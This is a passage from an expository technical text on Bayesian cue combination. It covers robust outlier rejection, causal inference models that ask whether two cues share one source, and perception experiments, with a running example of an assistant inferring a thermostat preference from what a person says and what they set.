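Statisticians call the same problem conflict resolution, and had already studied it for 50 years when O'Hagan and Pericchi reviewed the literature. They typically ask what happens to the posterior as one source moves ever further from the rest. Rejection of that source is complete if the posterior approaches the one we would get without it, and partial if the source keeps a limited influence however far away it is.

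Which of these happens depends first on the tails. In *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models*, Gagnon (2025) considers two kinds of tail. The first falls in proportion to 1/|y|^(α+1), where *y* is the distance. Student's t has this kind of tail, with α equal to its degrees of freedom. The second falls even more slowly, in proportion to 1/(|y| (log |y|)^(α+1)).

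The difference between Student-t tails and the slower-decaying ones matters when the amount of noise, σ, is unknown. With Student-t errors, a very distant observation multiplies the posterior by σ^α, so it no longer provides information about where the answer is but still makes large values of σ more plausible. An assistant learning how noisy people's statements are would therefore conclude from one bizarre remark that all their statements are somewhat noisier than it had thought. With the slower-decaying tails, this factor disappears and the observation has no effect on the posterior.

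The second condition is that there aren't too many outliers. For power-law tails, Gagnon's proof requires their share to be below 1/(α + 1), which is a quarter for three degrees of freedom. For the slower tails, the limit is half. He illustrates this by fitting a line to 20 points with a Gaussian model and a Student-t model with ten degrees of freedom, for which the limit is one in eleven. When he moved one point far away, the Gaussian line followed it and the Student-t line didn't. When he moved three points, which exceeded the limit, the Student-t line followed them much as the Gaussian one did.

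Desgagné and Gagnon (2016), in *Bayesian Robustness to Outliers in Linear Regression and Ratio Estimation*, had proved a related result for lines through the origin, using error distributions with the slower-decaying kind of tails. The good observations only need to outnumber the outliers on each side separately. Out of 25 observations, the model can reject 16 if eight are too high and eight too low, because nine good ones remain. If all the outliers are on the same side, it can reject at most 12.

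Heavy-tailed models are robust to outliers, but Gagnon points out that they are less precise than Gaussian models when there are no outliers, and that they require numerical approximation, while the Gaussian model has a formula.

A model protected against one kind of error may also be exposed to another. *On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models* (Pia and Vanhatalo, 2026) studies models that predict counts, such as the number of polar bears in an area, from environmental measurements. Some of these models can reject an absurdly high count, but Pia and Vanhatalo prove that none of the standard ones can reject an absurdly large environmental measurement. As the faulty measurement grows, the estimated effect of that environmental factor shrinks to zero, and so does the uncertainty about it. They fix this with a mixture that allows for faulty measurements, much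 as Knill's allows for figures that aren't circles. In their polar bear data, a single faulty value from a corrupted satellite image changed the results considerably.

The theory doesn't yet cover every model that people use. O'Hagan and Pericchi warned in 2012 that the existing proofs didn't begin to address models as complex as those in routine practice. Later work has extended those proofs to several kinds of regression, one at a time.

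### Two cues have no majority

Most of these results rely on a majority of good observations. People also seem to use the majority when there is one. De Gardelle and Summerfield, in *Robust averaging during perceptual judgment*, found that people judging the average of many elements tended to give extreme ones less weight or leave them out. But with only a few cues, as Landy and colleagues observe, it is often unclear which one is the outlier, and when there are only two, each is equally far from the other.

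In the thermostat example, heavy tails do little about this. At a large distance *d*, a Student-t likelihood with three degrees of freedom is proportional to σ³/d⁴. The distance between the cues is the same in both directions, so it cancels and leaves only the scales. The probability near the actions is therefore 1.5³, or about 3.4, times the probability near the statement. This gives a split of 77% to 23%, and moving the cues even further apart doesn't change it. If the two scales were equal, the split would be even, including when the person said 5 and set 35.

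A third source of information can settle which cue is the outlier. If the assistant adds the earlier prior for households, centred on 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, the lower peak for 14 and 23 disappears, leaving a single peak at 22.1. Gagnon's proof can likewise allow up to half of the observations to be outliers because it assumes a thin-tailed prior that agrees with the other half. But a prior can be wrong too, and Gagnon (2021) studies heavy-tailed priors that lose influence when they conflict with the data.

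Without a third source, the estimate depends on which cue the assistant expects to fail. Suppose again that the person says 14 degrees but sets the thermostat to 23. The most probable preference is 22.6 if only the statement has a heavy-tailed likelihood and 15.1 if only the actions do, even though the cues and their scales are the same in both cases. The choice of tails is an assumption about how often people misspeak and how often something other than their preference changes the thermostat. The assistant can't check that assumption from a single pair of cues.

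A heavy-tailed model also has to treat any cue it discounts as a mistake. If a person says what temperature a household ought to keep but sets the thermostat to what feels comfortable, neither cue is a mistake, and no choice of tails can represent that.

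## Inferring whether two cues share one source

*Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Körding, Beierholm and colleagues, 2007) extended the standard model of cue combination to allow for cues that are both right but have different sources. This lets a single model handle both cues that share a source and cues that conflict (Ghosh and Butler, 2026, *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*).

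### How the model generates two cues

The model assumes that a pair of cues has one source with probability p_common, the common-source prior, and otherwise has two. It draws hidden values from a Gaussian prior, using a single value for both cues if they share a source and an independent value for each cue if they don't. It then adds independent Gaussian noise to produce the cues. The observer receives only the cues and must infer the number of sources and their values.

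In the thermostat example, we assume a prior probability of 0.5 that the statement and the actions share one source, and a temperature prior with a mean of 21 degrees and a standard deviation of 4. As before, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 for the statement and 1 for the actions. In one household, the model might draw a single preference of 24, which noise turns into a statement of 22.5 and a setting of 24.5. In another, it might draw two separate temperatures, 19 behind the statement and 22.5 behind the setting, and after noise the person says 18 and sets 23.

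Most of the earlier calculations used a flat prior, which doesn't work here. If temperatures could lie anywhere on an unlimited scale, two separate sources would almost never fall within a few degrees of each other. The model would then treat every gap as noise around one source, however wide.

The two hypotheses are also crude, because the model has no hypothesis for sources that differ but are related. For example, someone who likes a warm house may also think that a fairly high temperature is proper.

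### Comparing one source with two

The observer needs the likelihood of both cues under each hypothesis. With one source, this means averaging over every temperature *s* that could lie behind them:

p(x₁, x₂ | one source) = ∫ p(x₁ | s) p(x₂ | s) p(s) ds.

All three factors are Gaussian, so the integral has an exact solution. With μ for the mean of the prior, σₚ for its standard deviation, and V = σ₁²σ₂² + σ₁²σₚ² + σ₂²σₚ², it is

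p(x₁, x₂ | one source) = exp(−½ [(x₁ − x₂)²σₚ² + (x₁ − μ)²σ₂² + (x₂ − μ)²σ₁²] / V) / (2π√V).

With two sources, the cues are independent, so the likelihood is the product of two bell curves. Each centres on μ, and its variance is the sum of the prior's variance and that of the noise:

p(x₁, x₂ | two sources) = N(x₁; μ, σ₁² + σₚ²) × N(x₂; μ, σ₂² + σₚ²),

where N(x; m, v) is the height at *x* of a bell curve with mean *m* and variance *v*. Bayes' rule then gives the common-source posterior. With L₁ and L₂ for the likelihoods under one source and two,

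p(one source | x₁, x₂) = p_common L₁ / (p_common L₁ + (1 − p_common) L₂).

When the cues are 18 and 23, L₁ is 0.00046 and L₂ is 0.0063. The cues are therefore about 14 times as probable if they have separate sources as if they share one, and the posterior probability of a common source is 0.07. When the cues are 22 and 23, L₁ is 0.0170 and L₂ is 0.0078, and the posterior probability of a common source is 0.69.

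The distance between the cues has the same effect on every candidate temperature, but it affects the two hypotheses differently. If there is one source, only noise can separate the cues, so the gap has a standard deviation of 1.8 degrees and a gap of five degrees is very unlikely. If there are two sources, the gap also includes the difference between two separately drawn temperatures, which raises its standard deviation to 5.9 degrees and makes a gap of five ordinary. A large conflict is therefore evidence against a common source, even before the assistant knows why the person might say one thing and do another.

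Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. If the person says 21 and sets 21, the posterior probability of a shared source only rises from 0.5 to 0.71, because separate sources often produce similar temperatures near the middle of the range. The evidence from disagreement has no such limit. If the person says 14 and sets 23, the posterior falls to about 1 in 25,000. Agreement on an unusual value is more informative than agreement on a common one. If the person says 30 and sets 30, the posterior is 0.95.

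A gap between two cues is weaker evidence of separate sources when the cues are noisier. If both of the assistant's standard deviations were three times as large, the posterior probability of a common source for cues of 18 and 23 degrees would rise from 0.07 to 0.48. The width of the prior has a smaller effect, and doubling it to 8 degrees raises the posterior only from 0.07 to 0.10.

### From probabilities to estimates

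The observer also needs the best estimate under each hypothesis. Zhu, Beierholm and Shams (2024), in *BCI Toolbox*, a software package for fitting the model, set these out as weighted averages. If there is one source, the estimate combines both cues and the prior:

ŝ(one source) = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂² + μ/σₚ²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + 1/σₚ²).

This is reliability-weighted averaging with the prior as a third cue. For 18 and 23, it gives 21.4. If there are two sources, each estimate uses one cue and the prior:

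ŝ₁(two sources) = (x₁/σ₁² + μ/σₚ²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σₚ²),

and similarly for the other cue. The temperature behind the statement is then 18.4 and the one behind the actions is 22.9. Both are slightly closer to 21 than the cues themselves.

The posterior doesn't determine how to turn these into an answer. Under model averaging, the observer mixes the one-source and two-source estimates in proportion to their probabilities:

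ŝ₁ = p(one source | x₁, x₂) × ŝ(one source) + p(two sources | x₁, x₂) × ŝ₁(two sources).

The result is the posterior mean, so it minimises expected squared error. For cues of 18 and 23, the estimated temperature behind the statement is 0.07 × 21.4 + 0.93 × 18.4, or about 18.6. The same calculation gives 22.8 for the actions. Model averaging therefore produces two estimates but doesn't determine which one the assistant should aim for.

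Under model selection, the observer adopts whichever hypothesis is more probable and ignores the other. This suits an observer who mainly wants to get the number of sources right, or wants the answers about the number of sources and their values to be consistent. Under probability matching, the observer chooses each hypothesis with probability equal to its posterior. For cues of 18 and 23, this observer would report 21.4 for both sources 7% of the time, and 18.4 and 22.9 the rest of the time.

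In the mild case, someone who matched probabilities would be right 57% of the time, compared with 69% for someone who always chose one source. However, Zhu and colleagues note that matching can be optimal if the observer is also trying to learn.

| Statement and actions | Common-source prior | Common-source posterior | Model averaging | Model selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 and 23 | 0 | 0 | 18.4 and 22.9 | 18.4 and 22.9 |
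| 18 and 23 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 18.6 and 22.8 | 18.4 and 22.9 |
| 18 and 23 | 0.8 | 0.23 | 19.1 and 22.6 | 18.4 and 22.9 |
| 18 and 23 | 1 | 1 | 21.4 and 21.4 | 21.4 and 21.4 |
| 22 and 23 | 0 | 0 | 21.9 and 22.9 | 21.9 and 22.9 |
| 22 and 23 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 22.4 and 22.7 | 22.6 and 22.6 |
| 22 and 23 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 22.5 and 22.6 | 22.6 and 22.6 |
| 22 and 23 | 1 | 1 | 22.6 and 22.6 | 22.6 and 22.6 |

The row with a common-source prior of 1 is forced fusion, and the row with a prior of 0 is full separation. No evidence can change a prior of 1, so an observer who starts there merges cues of 18 and 23 as readily as cues of 22 and 23. An observer who starts at 0 never uses one cue to improve the estimate from the other.

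Between these extremes, the inference depends on both the conflict between the cues and the prior. For cues of 18 and 23, raising the prior probability of a common source from 0.5 to 0.8 more than triples the posterior probability, but separate sources remain more probable. Model selection would merge these two cues only if the prior exceeded 0.93.

A common-source prior of 0.8 also changes the shape of the posterior. *Setting up for failure* (2025) describes how the posterior for one cue's source typically has two peaks when the cues are far apart, one for integration and one for separation. With a prior of 0.8, the posterior for the temperature behind the statement peaks at about 18.4 and 21.2. With a prior of 0.5, the upper peak shrinks to a shoulder.

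### How the influence of a cue rises and falls

Because the common-source posterior depends on the gap, model averaging doesn't give the cues fixed weights. Suppose the person always sets 23 and the common-source prior is 0.5. If they say 22, the settings raise the estimate for the statement's source by 0.5 degrees, compared with using the statement and the prior alone. If they say 21 or 20, the increase is about 0.8. It falls to 0.2 for a statement of 18 and to almost zero for 14. Under forced fusion, the increase would keep growing with the gap, reaching 3.1 degrees for a statement of 18.

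Shams and Beierholm (2022), in *Bayesian causal inference*, describe Knill's mixed prior for slant and Girshick and Banks's heavy-tailed likelihoods as equivalent or very similar to causal inference. They also show that the causal inference model can be written without an explicit step for inferring sources. It then uses a single prior over pairs of values, which mixes the case where the two values are the same with the case where they are independent.

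If the assistant is only estimating the temperature behind the settings, causal inference therefore works much like the earlier mixture of careful and careless statements. But in causal inference, a statement that gives no evidence about the settings can still be good evidence about something else, which the model also estimates.

### The first experiment: locating sounds and lights

Körding and colleagues tested the model with a laboratory version of the ventriloquist effect. Nineteen students saw a small patterned patch of light and heard a burst of noise, each lasting 35 milliseconds. The researchers independently chose one of five positions for the light and one for the sound, from 10 degrees left of centre to 10 degrees right, so the positions matched in about a fifth of the pairs. After each pair, the students pressed one button for the position of the light and another for the position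 of the sound. From the two answers, the researchers could see whether the students had merged the signals or kept them apart.

The researchers fitted the model's four parameters to 250 response frequencies, one for each combination of positions, sense and button. The model explained 97% of the variance (R² = 0.97), whereas forced fusion explained 56%. The close fit wasn't the result of overfitting, because when the researchers fitted the parameters to half of the data, R² was 0.98 for that half and 0.96 for the other.

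The fitted noise had a standard deviation of 2.1 degrees for vision and 9.2 for hearing. Ignoring the prior for position, forced fusion would therefore move the perceived sound about 95% of the way to the light. The light's actual influence was much smaller and declined as the distance between the light and the sound increased. The fitted prior probability of a common source was only 0.28, which explains why even nearby lights had a limited effect.

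Such a fitted value might not mean anything, since different combinations of parameters could produce the same data. Zhu and colleagues checked this by simulating responses with known parameters and fitting the model to them. The software recovered the parameters well, though they warn that estimates are less reliable if participants report only one of the two signals.

Körding and colleagues also compared the model with several rivals. Two, from Roach and colleagues and from Bresciani and colleagues, use a prior that makes nearby pairs of positions more probable than distant ones, without separate hypotheses about sources. Distant pairs keep a fixed probability in the Roach model but are almost impossible in the Bresciani model. Another uses the causal inference model but estimates the most probable position instead of minimising squared error. The table gives the average difference in log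 likelihood per participant, with its standard error.

| Model | Log likelihood relative to causal inference |
|---|---|
| Causal inference with model averaging | 0 |
| Causal inference, most probable position | −11 ± 3 |
| Roach prior | −18 ± 6 |
| Bresciani prior | −22 ± 6 |
| Full separation | −25 ± 7 |
| Forced fusion | −311 ± 28 |

These are natural logarithms, so a difference of 11 means the data are about 60,000 times less probable under the rival model. All the differences are decisive by the usual standards, even after correcting for the number of parameters.

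Forced fusion was easy to outperform because most of the pairs didn't match. Full separation came much closer to the fit of causal inference. *The neural dynamics of hierarchical Bayesian causal inference in multisensory perception* reports the same pattern in a task where people judged numbers of lights and sounds. R² was 0.87 for causal inference, 0.85 for full separation and 0.62 for forced fusion. So a good overall fit is only weak evidence that people combine cues in the way the causal inference model describes.

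The stronger evidence against full separation is the light's effect on where people heard the sound. If people never combined the two cues, that effect should have been very small, but Körding and colleagues found that it was significantly larger.

### The second experiment: sounds that seem to move away from the light

If people infer whether two signals have one source, they should be able to report what they inferred. Körding and colleagues tested this on data from another group's earlier experiment. Participants in that experiment pointed to where they heard a sound and said whether the sound and a light seemed to have one cause or two.

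People reported one cause more often when the light and the sound were closer together, and the model explained 72% of the variance in these reports. When they reported one cause, they pointed very near the light. But when they reported two, they tended to point to the side of the sound's true position farther from the light. Earlier models couldn't explain this, since they only allowed the light to shift the sound's perceived position toward it.

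The causal inference model has no repulsion in it either, but it reproduces the result and explains 87% of the variance in the pointing errors. Körding and colleagues attribute the apparent repulsion to selection. Suppose the sound is straight ahead and the light is 5 degrees to the right. Hearing is noisy, so the sound seems to come from the right on some trials and from the left on others. The person concludes that there is one source when the sound seems close to the light, and two when it seems far away. The trials judged to have two sources are therefore mostly those on which noise had already moved the perceived sound to the left, away from the light.

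We can estimate the size of the effect with a simplified model. The researchers took the standard deviation of hearing in this experiment to be 7.6 degrees. If people see the light exactly where it is, and report one source whenever the sound seems to be within 8 degrees of it, they will report two sources on about 39% of trials. On those trials, the sound will seem to come from 5.4 degrees left of centre on average, even though the average over all trials is zero and the light hasn't pushed any individual sound to the left.

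This is better evidence for the model than the fit to the first experiment, because the model explains a result that seemed to contradict the idea of cue combination. The researchers also had less freedom to adjust the model. They took the noise in hearing and pointing from other experiments, fitted only the common-source prior and the width of the position prior, and used the same values for the judgements about causes and for the pointing.

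The same selection effect would arise with thermostat records. If an analyst selected the households that the model classified as having two sources, some would really have one, with unusually large errors in opposite directions. The average gap in the selected group would therefore exaggerate the real difference between what these people mean and what they do.

### Which decision rule people use

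The 2007 experiments assumed model averaging and didn't compare it with model selection or probability matching. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* (Wozny, Beierholm and Shams, 2010) compared the three with 146 participants. Lights and sounds again came from five positions, but participants reported each position by moving a cursor instead of pressing one of five buttons, which gave a continuous measure.

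The three rules predict differently shaped distributions of responses to the sound. Model averaging should usually produce one cluster, which shifts towards the light when the conflict is moderate. Model selection should produce two distinct clusters, one near the light and one where the person would locate the sound if there were no light. Probability matching should also produce two clusters, but with more overlap, because the person sometimes chooses the less probable hypothesis.

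For 110 of the 146 participants, one of the three rules fitted clearly better than the other two. The best rule was probability matching for 82 of them (75%), averaging for 18 (16%) and selection for 10 (9%). Across all 146 participants, the shares were 64%, 18% and 18%.

The result is surprising because matching reduces accuracy so much, but people may only appear to match probabilities. In the model, probability matching is the same as model selection with a threshold that changes at random from trial to trial instead of staying at 0.5. Wozny and colleagues found that giving each person their own fixed threshold made little difference, but a person whose threshold drifted during the 45-minute session might still appear to match probabilities.

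Other studies disagree about which rule fits best. In the experiment on numbers of lights and sounds, model averaging fitted the group's data better than model selection or probability matching. Liu and colleagues found that probability matching fitted their data slightly better, though model averaging often fitted as well and model selection was consistently the worst.

They also found that the choice of rule mattered much less than the assumptions about noise and the prior. Their best model combined the uneven noise described earlier with a prior that had a narrow peak straight ahead and broad tails, instead of the usual Gaussian. Since Wozny and colleagues used the usual assumptions, some of the differences they attributed to decision rules may have come from describing the noise or the prior poorly.

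The fitted common-source prior also varies between experiments. It was 0.28 in the 2007 experiment and averaged 0.57 in the one by Wozny and colleagues, although both used the same five-by-five design, in which only a fifth of the pairs matched. An assistant therefore cannot adopt either value as a constant of human perception.

The assistant has no obvious reason to copy people. If it has to tell the person what it has concluded, selection may suit it better than averaging, because "you seem to have two different temperatures in mind" is easier to check than a pair of slightly blended values.

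### How well the model is established

Causal inference describes people better than forced fusion does when conflicts are large. But in *Decoding self-motion*, a review of how people judge their own movement from sight and the balance organs, Sun, Chen and Zeng (2026) caution that this only shows that people don't always merge cues. Other explanations could produce the same decline in influence, including the robust combination described in the previous section, or a simple rule that merges cues whenever the gap between them is below some threshold. Studies that don't test these alternatives can't show that people calculate a common-source posterior.

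The tests are also less strict than those of reliability weighting, which based their predictions on single-cue trials. In the 2007 experiment, the researchers estimated the noise from the trials with both cues and set aside the single-cue trials, because attention might differ between the two. This was probably wise, since Liu and colleagues later found that noise in hearing was about 1.6 times as large when a light accompanied the sound, and noise in vision about 1.1 times as large when a sound accompanied the light. But it gave the model more freedom to fit the data.

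Confirmed new predictions support a model more convincingly than fits to existing data. Shams and Beierholm, who co-wrote the 2007 paper, review evidence from many other tasks, including the rubber-hand illusion. In this illusion, a person watches a fake hand being stroked while their own hidden hand is stroked in the same rhythm, and comes to feel that the fake hand is theirs. Samad and colleagues built a causal inference model in which what the person sees and feels may come from one hand or two. The model predicted that the illusion could occur without stroking if the hands were close enough, and the researchers confirmed this with participants' reports and skin conductance measurements. It also predicted that the illusion would disappear at distances of 30 cm or more, which agrees with earlier data.

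The model can also be useful whether or not it describes people. *Perception-Inspired Bayesian Causal Fusion for Audiovisual Source Localization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a system that locates sounds with microphones and a camera. One network estimates the direction of a sound, and another finds visible objects that could have made it, such as a dog for a bark. The common-source posterior then determines how much the object's position affects the estimated direction. This matters because a sound may come from outside the camera's view even when a plausible object is visible. Among sounds with at least one such object in the picture, only a third came from within view.

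With sound alone, the average error was 30.4 degrees. Always fusing the sound with the nearest plausible object doubled the error to 61.5 degrees. Causal inference avoided nearly all the harm from false matches, with an error of 29.5 degrees, but a crude rule that fused the two whenever they were less than 20 degrees apart did almost as well, at 29.6. For sounds from within view, causal inference lost most of the benefit of true matches. Its error was 25.4 degrees, compared with 12.7 for forced fusion, which also did much better than the crude rule.

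A possible reason is that the model assumed too little noise in the sound cue. Lee and colleagues estimated from training data that the typical error in the sound's direction was 14.7 degrees, but the average error for visible sounds in the test was about 28. If the noise is larger than the model assumes, two cues from one source will often seem to conflict. An assistant that underestimated how loosely people talk about temperature would likewise mistake one preference for two.

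## What makes people treat two signals as one

How probable people think it is that two signals share a source depends partly on their common-source prior, which doesn't simply match how often the signals in front of them share one. In *Bayesian comparison of explicit and implicit causal inference strategies*, Acerbi, Dokka and colleagues (2018) gave 11 people two cues to the direction they were moving. One was a moving visual scene, and the other was real motion, which people sense with the balance organs of the inner ear. The two directions matched on only 20% of trials, yet the fitted prior averaged 0.56, about the same as in Wozny and colleagues' experiment with lights and sounds. Acerbi and colleagues never told participants whether their answers were right, so participants had little chance to learn the true rate. They may have relied on everyday experience, in which the motion people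 see usually agrees with the motion they feel.

People's prior expectation of a common source seems to change with circumstances. Kayser and Heuer (2025), in *Perceived Multisensory Common Cause Relations Shape the Ventriloquism Effect*, describe earlier experiments on vision and movement in which people combined the cues less when other trials gave less evidence of a common source. They also cite Badde, Navarro and Landy, who found that attending to only sight or only touch lowered people's expectation of a common source for the two.

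### A speaker who addresses the listener

When a waiter turns to a customer and offers a table, his gaze and words belong together, but a cough while he looks away has nothing to do with the offer. *Prior expectations guide multisensory integration during face-to-face communication* (Mazzi, Ferrari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are more inclined to combine a speaker's voice and body when both suggest that she wants to communicate.

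In the first experiment, 34 Italian speakers watched videos of a woman who appeared straight ahead or 9 degrees to either side. Her voice came through headphones from one of the same three positions, which the researchers chose independently of where she appeared, so it was 0, 9 or 18 degrees from her body. In communicative blocks, the woman raised her head, looked at the camera and said a word. In the other blocks, participants saw a still picture of her looking down and heard her make a meaningless "a" sound. After each clip, a letter on the screen indicated whether to report the position of the voice or the body, and participants answered by pressing one of three keys. Each person completed 648 trials.

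The researchers tried to make the communicative blocks feel like a conversation. They told participants that the woman was talking to them over a live connection, and asked them to guess the theme behind each block of nine words. For example, "sun", "holidays" and "beach" suggested summer.

The results clearly contradicted forced fusion, which assumes that people always merge the cues and so predicts that they report the same position for the voice as for the body. On a scale from 0 (voice only) to 1 (video only), the weight of the video was 0.83 higher when people reported the body than when they reported the voice. The video also affected the perceived position of the voice less when the two were 18 degrees apart than when they were 9 degrees apart. Causal inference with separate parameters for the two kinds of block had an R² of 0.94 and fitted much better than forced fusion.

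Communicative intent made no difference to where people heard the voice in this experiment, yet the fitted common-source prior was 0.08 higher in communicative blocks (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.15). Mazzi and colleagues think two effects cancelled out. The higher prior would make people merge the voice and video more often in communicative blocks. But the meaningless clips lasted only half a second, compared with an average of 1.5 seconds for the communicative ones, and short sounds are harder to locate. The fitted noise in hearing was 0.85 degrees higher for the short clips, which would give the video more weight whenever people merged the cues.

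They therefore lengthened the meaningless clips to 1.5 seconds and repeated the experiment with another 34 people, all of whom could locate the voice well on its own. The noise no longer differed significantly, and the fitted prior was 0.11 higher in communicative blocks (0.04 to 0.18). This time, people's judgements also changed. In communicative blocks, they gave the video about 0.06 more weight when judging where the voice came from. That shifts the judged location towards the video by about half a degree when the two are 9 degrees apart, and by about one degree when they are 18 degrees apart.

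Raising the assistant's prior by 0.11, from 0.5 to 0.61, would also have modest effects on the thermostat problem. The posterior probability of a common source would rise from 0.69 to 0.77 for temperatures of 22 and 23, and from 0.07 to 0.10 for 18 and 23. The change matters most for gaps between these two sizes. If the two temperatures are centred on 21, an assistant that adopts the more probable hypothesis would merge them when they differ by up to 3.1 degrees, instead of 2.5.

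It isn't clear that communicative intent caused the increase. Mazzi and colleagues considered whether a woman who looks up attracts attention, which would make her position clearer and give the video more weight. The fitted visual noise didn't differ significantly in either experiment, which counts against this. But attention could still be the cause if it can change the prior itself, as Badde and colleagues found for sight and touch.

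Mazzi and colleagues acknowledge that the blocks also differed in several other ways. The communicative clips had movement, meaningful words and a theme to guess, so they demanded more attention and may have been more arousing. Better controls would show the speaker moving but looking away from the listener, or speaking a language the listener doesn't know.

Even if intent is the cause, participants were judging where a voice came from, not what the speaker wanted. A listener can be certain that a voice and a face belong to the same woman and still doubt that her words and behaviour reflect the same goal.

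### Why some mismatched syllables fuse

Whether people merge two signals also depends on what the signals contain. In the McGurk effect, people who hear "ba" while watching lips that form "ga" often hear "da", a syllable that is in neither signal. This is surprising because the two signals are physically incompatible, since a speaker has to close their lips to say "ba" but not to say "ga".

Magnotti and Beauchamp (2017), in *A Causal Inference Model Explains Perception of the McGurk Effect*, tested 60 people online with all nine combinations of voice and lips for "ba", "da" and "ga". When the voice was "ba" and the lips were "ga", participants reported "da" on 40% of trials. When the voice was "ga" and the lips were "ba", they reported "da" on only 2% of trials and nearly always heard the voice's syllable. Both pairs contain the same two syllables, so the difference between the syllables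 can't by itself determine whether people merge them.

Magnotti and Beauchamp's model represents each syllable as a point on a plane, with one axis for how it sounds and one for how it looks. "Da" lies between "ba" and "ga" on both axes, but slightly closer to "ba" in sound and to "ga" in appearance. Merging a heard "ba" with a seen "ga" therefore gives a point close to "da", and one person saying "da" becomes a plausible source of both signals. Merging a heard "ga" with a seen "ba" gives a point that fits "da" less well, so two separate talkers become the better explanation. In that case, the model assumes people report the syllable in the audio.

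| Voice and lips | What people reported | Causal inference | Forced fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ba" and "ga" | 57% "ba", 40% "da" | 51% "ba", 49% "da" | over 99% "da" |
| "ga" and "ba" | 96% "ga", 2% "da" | 97% "ga" | over 99% "da" |

The prior probability of a common source was 0.5 for every pair, so the predicted difference comes from how well a single syllable explains both signals. Across all six mismatched pairs, the causal inference model's predictions correlated with reports at 0.95, compared with 0.21 for the forced fusion model.

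The researchers chose plausible parameter values by hand instead of fitting them to these data, and placed the syllables using earlier studies of which ones people confuse. This makes overfitting less likely, but the explanation depends on exactly where "da" lies. The only rival model they tested was forced fusion.

The same kind of asymmetry could arise with the thermostat. If people tend to name temperatures slightly lower than the ones they set, then saying "20" and setting it to 22 is better evidence of a single preference than saying "22" and setting it to 20, although the gap is the same size.

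### Noticing a mismatch but merging anyway

In an earlier experiment that Magnotti and Beauchamp discuss, the voice and the face came from people of different genders. Participants could tell that the genders differed, but the McGurk effect was as strong as when they matched. This result is hard to explain by causal inference, because a gender mismatch is strong evidence that there are two talkers.

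Magnotti and Beauchamp offer two explanations. The first is model averaging, in which the merged estimate keeps some weight even when two talkers are more probable than one. If the posterior probability of one talker is 0.4, someone should report two talkers but might still hear "da". This explains how the effect could survive the gender mismatch, but not why it didn't weaken, since a lower posterior should reduce the weight of the merged estimate. The second explanation is that stronger evidence, such as the voice and lips being in the same place at the same time, outweighs gender. That fits better, but only if gender barely affects the posterior.

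Results on timing also suggest that people may not use one judgement about sources for every purpose. The McGurk effect weakens as the delay between the voice and the lips grows, as causal inference predicts, but it still occurs at delays where the same people judge the two to be out of sync. Someone could decide that the face and the voice belong to different people and still use the lips to identify the syllable.

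In other experiments, what people hear is closely linked to what they believe about the source. Meijer and Noppeney (2023), in *Metacognition in the audiovisual McGurk illusion*, played 14 people noisy recordings of syllables with video and asked them which consonant they heard, whether the sound and the video came from the same recording, and how confident they were. The mismatched pairs combined a spoken "b" or "p" with lips forming "g" or "k". Participants judged that the sound and the video came from the same recording more often when they misheard the consonant than when they heard it correctly.

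People didn't always notice these conflicts. When participants heard "g" or "k" and thought the recordings matched, they were about as confident as they were with recordings that did match. They were less confident when they heard "d" or "t", so they seem to have still sensed some conflict. On average, they were more confident about what they heard in the mismatched pairs than about what they perceived from the voice or the lips alone. People therefore show the unwarranted certainty that forced fusion produces in theory, at least with noisy speech.

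### Ideal inference or a simple threshold

People might merge two cues whenever the gap between them is below a fixed threshold, however noisy the cues are. This heuristic is harder to distinguish from causal inference than forced fusion is. If both cues in the thermostat example were twice as noisy, an ideal observer with a prior of 0.5 would raise the limit for merging from 2.5 degrees to 3.6, while an observer with a fixed threshold would keep it at 2.5.

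Mazzi and colleagues added this heuristic to their comparison, along with one in which people merge the cues at random. The fixed threshold fitted best in both experiments, but its predictions were very similar to those of causal inference, and both explained about 95% of the variance. The heuristic also explains the second experiment in much the same way as causal inference, because the fitted threshold was 1.8 degrees wider in communicative blocks.

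The two models disagree about the first experiment, in which the fitted threshold hardly differed between the two kinds of block. The higher common-source prior in that experiment may therefore have been a by-product of assuming ideal inference. Suppose an assistant merges temperatures within 2.5 degrees of each other for everyone, including people whose cues are twice as noisy. An analyst who assumes the assistant is an ideal observer would conclude that its prior is 0.50 for most people and 0.45 for those with noisier cues. In the first experiment, the meaningless clips likewise had more noise in hearing and a lower fitted prior. The second experiment is better evidence that people's tendency to merge really changed, because both models find a difference and the noise was similar.

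The threshold model's better fit doesn't necessarily mean that people ignore noise. Mazzi and colleagues assumed model averaging in their causal inference model, whereas the threshold model either merges the cues completely or keeps them apart, and some of its advantage could come from that difference. Mazzi and colleagues also kept the video equally clear throughout, although varying a cue's reliability is the best way to tell the two models apart.

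Acerbi and colleagues varied the clarity of the visual scene across three levels. The direction of motion shown in the scene differed from the participant's real direction by up to 40 degrees. In one task, participants said whether the two directions were the same, which is an explicit judgement about sources. In the other, they said whether their real motion was to the left or right of straight ahead, so any inference about sources was only implicit. The table gives the estimated probability that each strategy was the most common, allowing for chance differences.

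| Data | Ideal causal inference | Fixed threshold | Ignoring the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Left or right | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| All tasks together | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.08 (left-or-right task only) |

The left-or-right judgements didn't show whether people infer sources at all, even though each person made at least 2,100. All three strategies fitted these judgements about equally well, probably because they all predicted behaviour close to forced fusion in this task. The researchers could largely rule out forced fusion only when they combined data from the tasks and included single-cue trials. The combined data favoured the fixed threshold, but this isn't strong evidence because the explicit judgements alone had favoured ideal inference.

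The average fitted threshold was 26.5 degrees. Near straight ahead, this is about 3.5 standard deviations of the expected difference between the cues when the visual scene was clearest, but only 2 when it was least clear. Someone using this threshold would therefore merge badly conflicting cues when the scene is clear, and separate cues that could easily share a source when it is unclear.

Comparisons like these also depend on the assumed noise and prior. Liu and colleagues estimated uneven noise and a peaked prior from trials with a light or a sound alone, and these estimates also accounted well for trials with both. Mazzi and colleagues used the conventional constant noise and Gaussian prior, so their threshold model may have fitted better partly because it compensated for errors in those assumptions. This is less of a concern for Acerbi and colleagues, who also tested noise that grew towards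 the sides. They found strong evidence for it in the combined data, and the threshold model still fitted better.

### Learning from a mismatch

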